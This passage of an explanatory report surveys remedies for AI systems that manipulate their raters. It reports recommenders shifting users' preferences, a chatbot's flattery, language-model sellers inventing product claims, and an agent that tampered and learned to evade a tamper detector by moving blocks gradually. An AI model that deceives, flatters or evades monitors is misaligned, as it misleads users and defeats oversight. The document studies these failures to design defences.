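where U is the total reward and Z₀ stands for the preferences users would have had if the system had taken a default action. Because Z₀ doesn't depend on a, the system gains nothing by changing users.

In the earlier flattery example, users' taste for flattery was 1 + 0.25x when the chatbot flattered them by x, and a chatbot that planned for its influence chose x = 2. If training holds taste at its original value of 1, the best choice is x = 1. If training instead holds taste at its current value, the chatbot has no incentive to change users' taste, but its flattery still raises it. Each round sets x to users' latest taste, so flattery rises to 1.33, as it does under ordinary retraining.

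Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream. It can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person off a short path into a river for a reward of 10. If training scores every plan as though the person were still on the short path, the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Likewise, a recommender trained this way should not try to create a taste for conspiracy theories, but could still recommend them to users who developed that taste for other reasons.

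They then tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still changed, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat.

The method therefore protects users only if side effects are mostly harmless when nobody is trying to cause them. It also requires an estimate of how preferences would have developed otherwise. A developer can't get this estimate from experiments alone over more than one step, and has to rely on a model of users and further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate it directly in the simulation.

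A developer can instead penalise a recommender for changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, such as users' initial preferences or those they would develop if they saw random recommendations. The penalty is the value of the chosen items under the predicted preferences minus their value under the safe ones.

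In the flattery example, the penalty would be 0.25x² if users' original taste were the safe standard. Subtracting the full penalty from the rating lowers the planner's choice from 2 to 1, and subtracting half of it lowers the choice to 1.33. So the penalty can also limit changes that happen without any incentive, if the developer chooses a suitable standard and weight.

In simulated experiments, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, the short-sighted recommender scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty, and the long-term one scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one. Part of the penalised recommender's advantage is to be expected, because it was trained to do well on a measure of this kind.

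The penalised recommenders still generated engagement. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of safe shifts are incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless changes. For example, it might penalise a recommender whose good suggestions led a user to enjoy opera.

### Penalties for AI merchants

The rated party can also be an AI system that sells things. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings and competed for customers. Even when the models were instructed to be honest, 63 to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

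The marketplace in the simulation couldn't check these claims and received only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The researchers used a threshold τ of 7.5% and a λ of about 3.6. With complaints from 6% of buyers, a seller loses nothing. With complaints from 20%, a seller with no reputation loses 0.125c and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.575c. The heavier penalty for trusted sellers compensates for an assumption in the model that buyers are less likely to detect a trusted seller's lies.

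Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89 to 96% under five others. But the penalty alone barely changed how much the models made up. It protected buyers mainly by moving trade away from dishonest sellers. Hui and colleagues believe eBay's ban on critical ratings of buyers had a similar effect.

The models became more honest only when, after their reputation fell, the researchers also gave them a note prompting them to reconsider whatever might have lost them sales. When the models kept this lesson in memory, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A more general note, given at the same moments, had almost no effect.

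Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest, since the models lied less only when lying reduced their sales. But they also report that a version of the note that appeared in every round made the models honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note's wording may therefore explain much of the change. A real marketplace could impose the penalty on its sellers, but it could not easily add a note to the instructions of a seller's own AI system.

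This was a test of a marketplace rule, since the models' weights never changed. A model that trained on its sales might learn to prevent complaints instead of telling the truth, and the simulated sellers had no way to pressure or placate their buyers. Yang and colleagues do consider a seller that keeps its complaints exactly at the threshold. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and a fraction p of misled buyers complain, such a seller can make up a share of its added claims equal to

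0.025 / (p − 0.05).

This is 10% if 30% of misled buyers complain and 50% if only 10% do. The penalty would therefore be much weaker if dissatisfied buyers stayed silent.

### Rules for human raters and their counterparts in training

Researchers have tested training methods that correspond to some of the rules that make human ratings more honest. The other rules have so far been connected to training only by analogy.

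| Rule for human ratings | Nearest counterpart in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A third party chooses and pays the rater | An outside organisation supplies the grader | Analogy; the tests above did not vary who supplied the ratings |
| The rated party can't identify the rater | The system receives no description of the user | Indirect test: less targeting, but more flattery for everyone |
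| Random assignment of raters | Moving learners between groups of users | Tested in simulations, with mixed results |
| Someone repeats the measurement | A detector penalises tampering, or users rate again after the outcome | Tested: the detector failed, and later ratings helped shoppers |
| Some ratings serve only for monitoring | A detector decides whether to release a system | Proposed by Uesato and colleagues, not tested by them |

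Having a third party pay the auditors worked in Gujarat because they no longer relied for income on the factories they audited. An AI grader doesn't rely on the model it grades for income, so replacing it with an outside grader would not remove the same pressure. Using an outside grader might stop a developer from choosing a lenient one, but training would teach the model to exploit the outside grader's mistakes just as readily as a lenient grader's.

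Hiding a rater's identity protects against revenge, which requires identifying whom to punish, but it protects less against flattery. When Zhang and colleagues' chatbot was given users' goals, it targeted its flattery at people who wanted validation. Without that information, it flattered users more generally. They ran these versions to understand the behaviour, not to test privacy as a remedy, but the result suggests that withholding information about users can spread the harm to more of them instead of preventing it.

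Krueger and colleagues' remedy for their news service is closer to random assignment. It moved each learner to a different group of users at every step, so a learner gains less from changing its users, because another learner will soon serve them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried this alongside their own method. It slowed the change in users' preferences at first, but it also made the recommendations more accurate, and eventually preferences changed more than they would have without it. Gujarat's regulator didn't have this problem, because rotating auditors doesn't make factories better at influencing them.

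A check can fail once it becomes part of training. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering in the apple-gathering world. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had trained without it. They then used it in training a new agent, to penalise tampering and to end an episode whenever tampering seemed likely. That agent still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without setting off the detector. It had learned to move each block a little at a time, whereas the earlier agents had moved one block to the desired place.

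The repeat measurements in Gujarat were harder to evade than the detector because engineers measured the pollution itself, while the detector checked for familiar signs of cheating. Hindsight ratings are more like the engineers' measurements when they are based on a fact, such as a television's resolution.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector only to decide whether to deploy a system. Their results give this idea some support, because the detector worked well on an agent that had never trained against it. Cursor's experience also gives it some support, since the edit count that revealed its model's evasion was not part of the reward at the time.

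But a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes is selecting for models that evade the check. If each model that tampers has a 10% chance of escaping detection, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten such models will pass. To keep the check useful, the developer would have to limit the number of attempts or find out why a model failed before training another.
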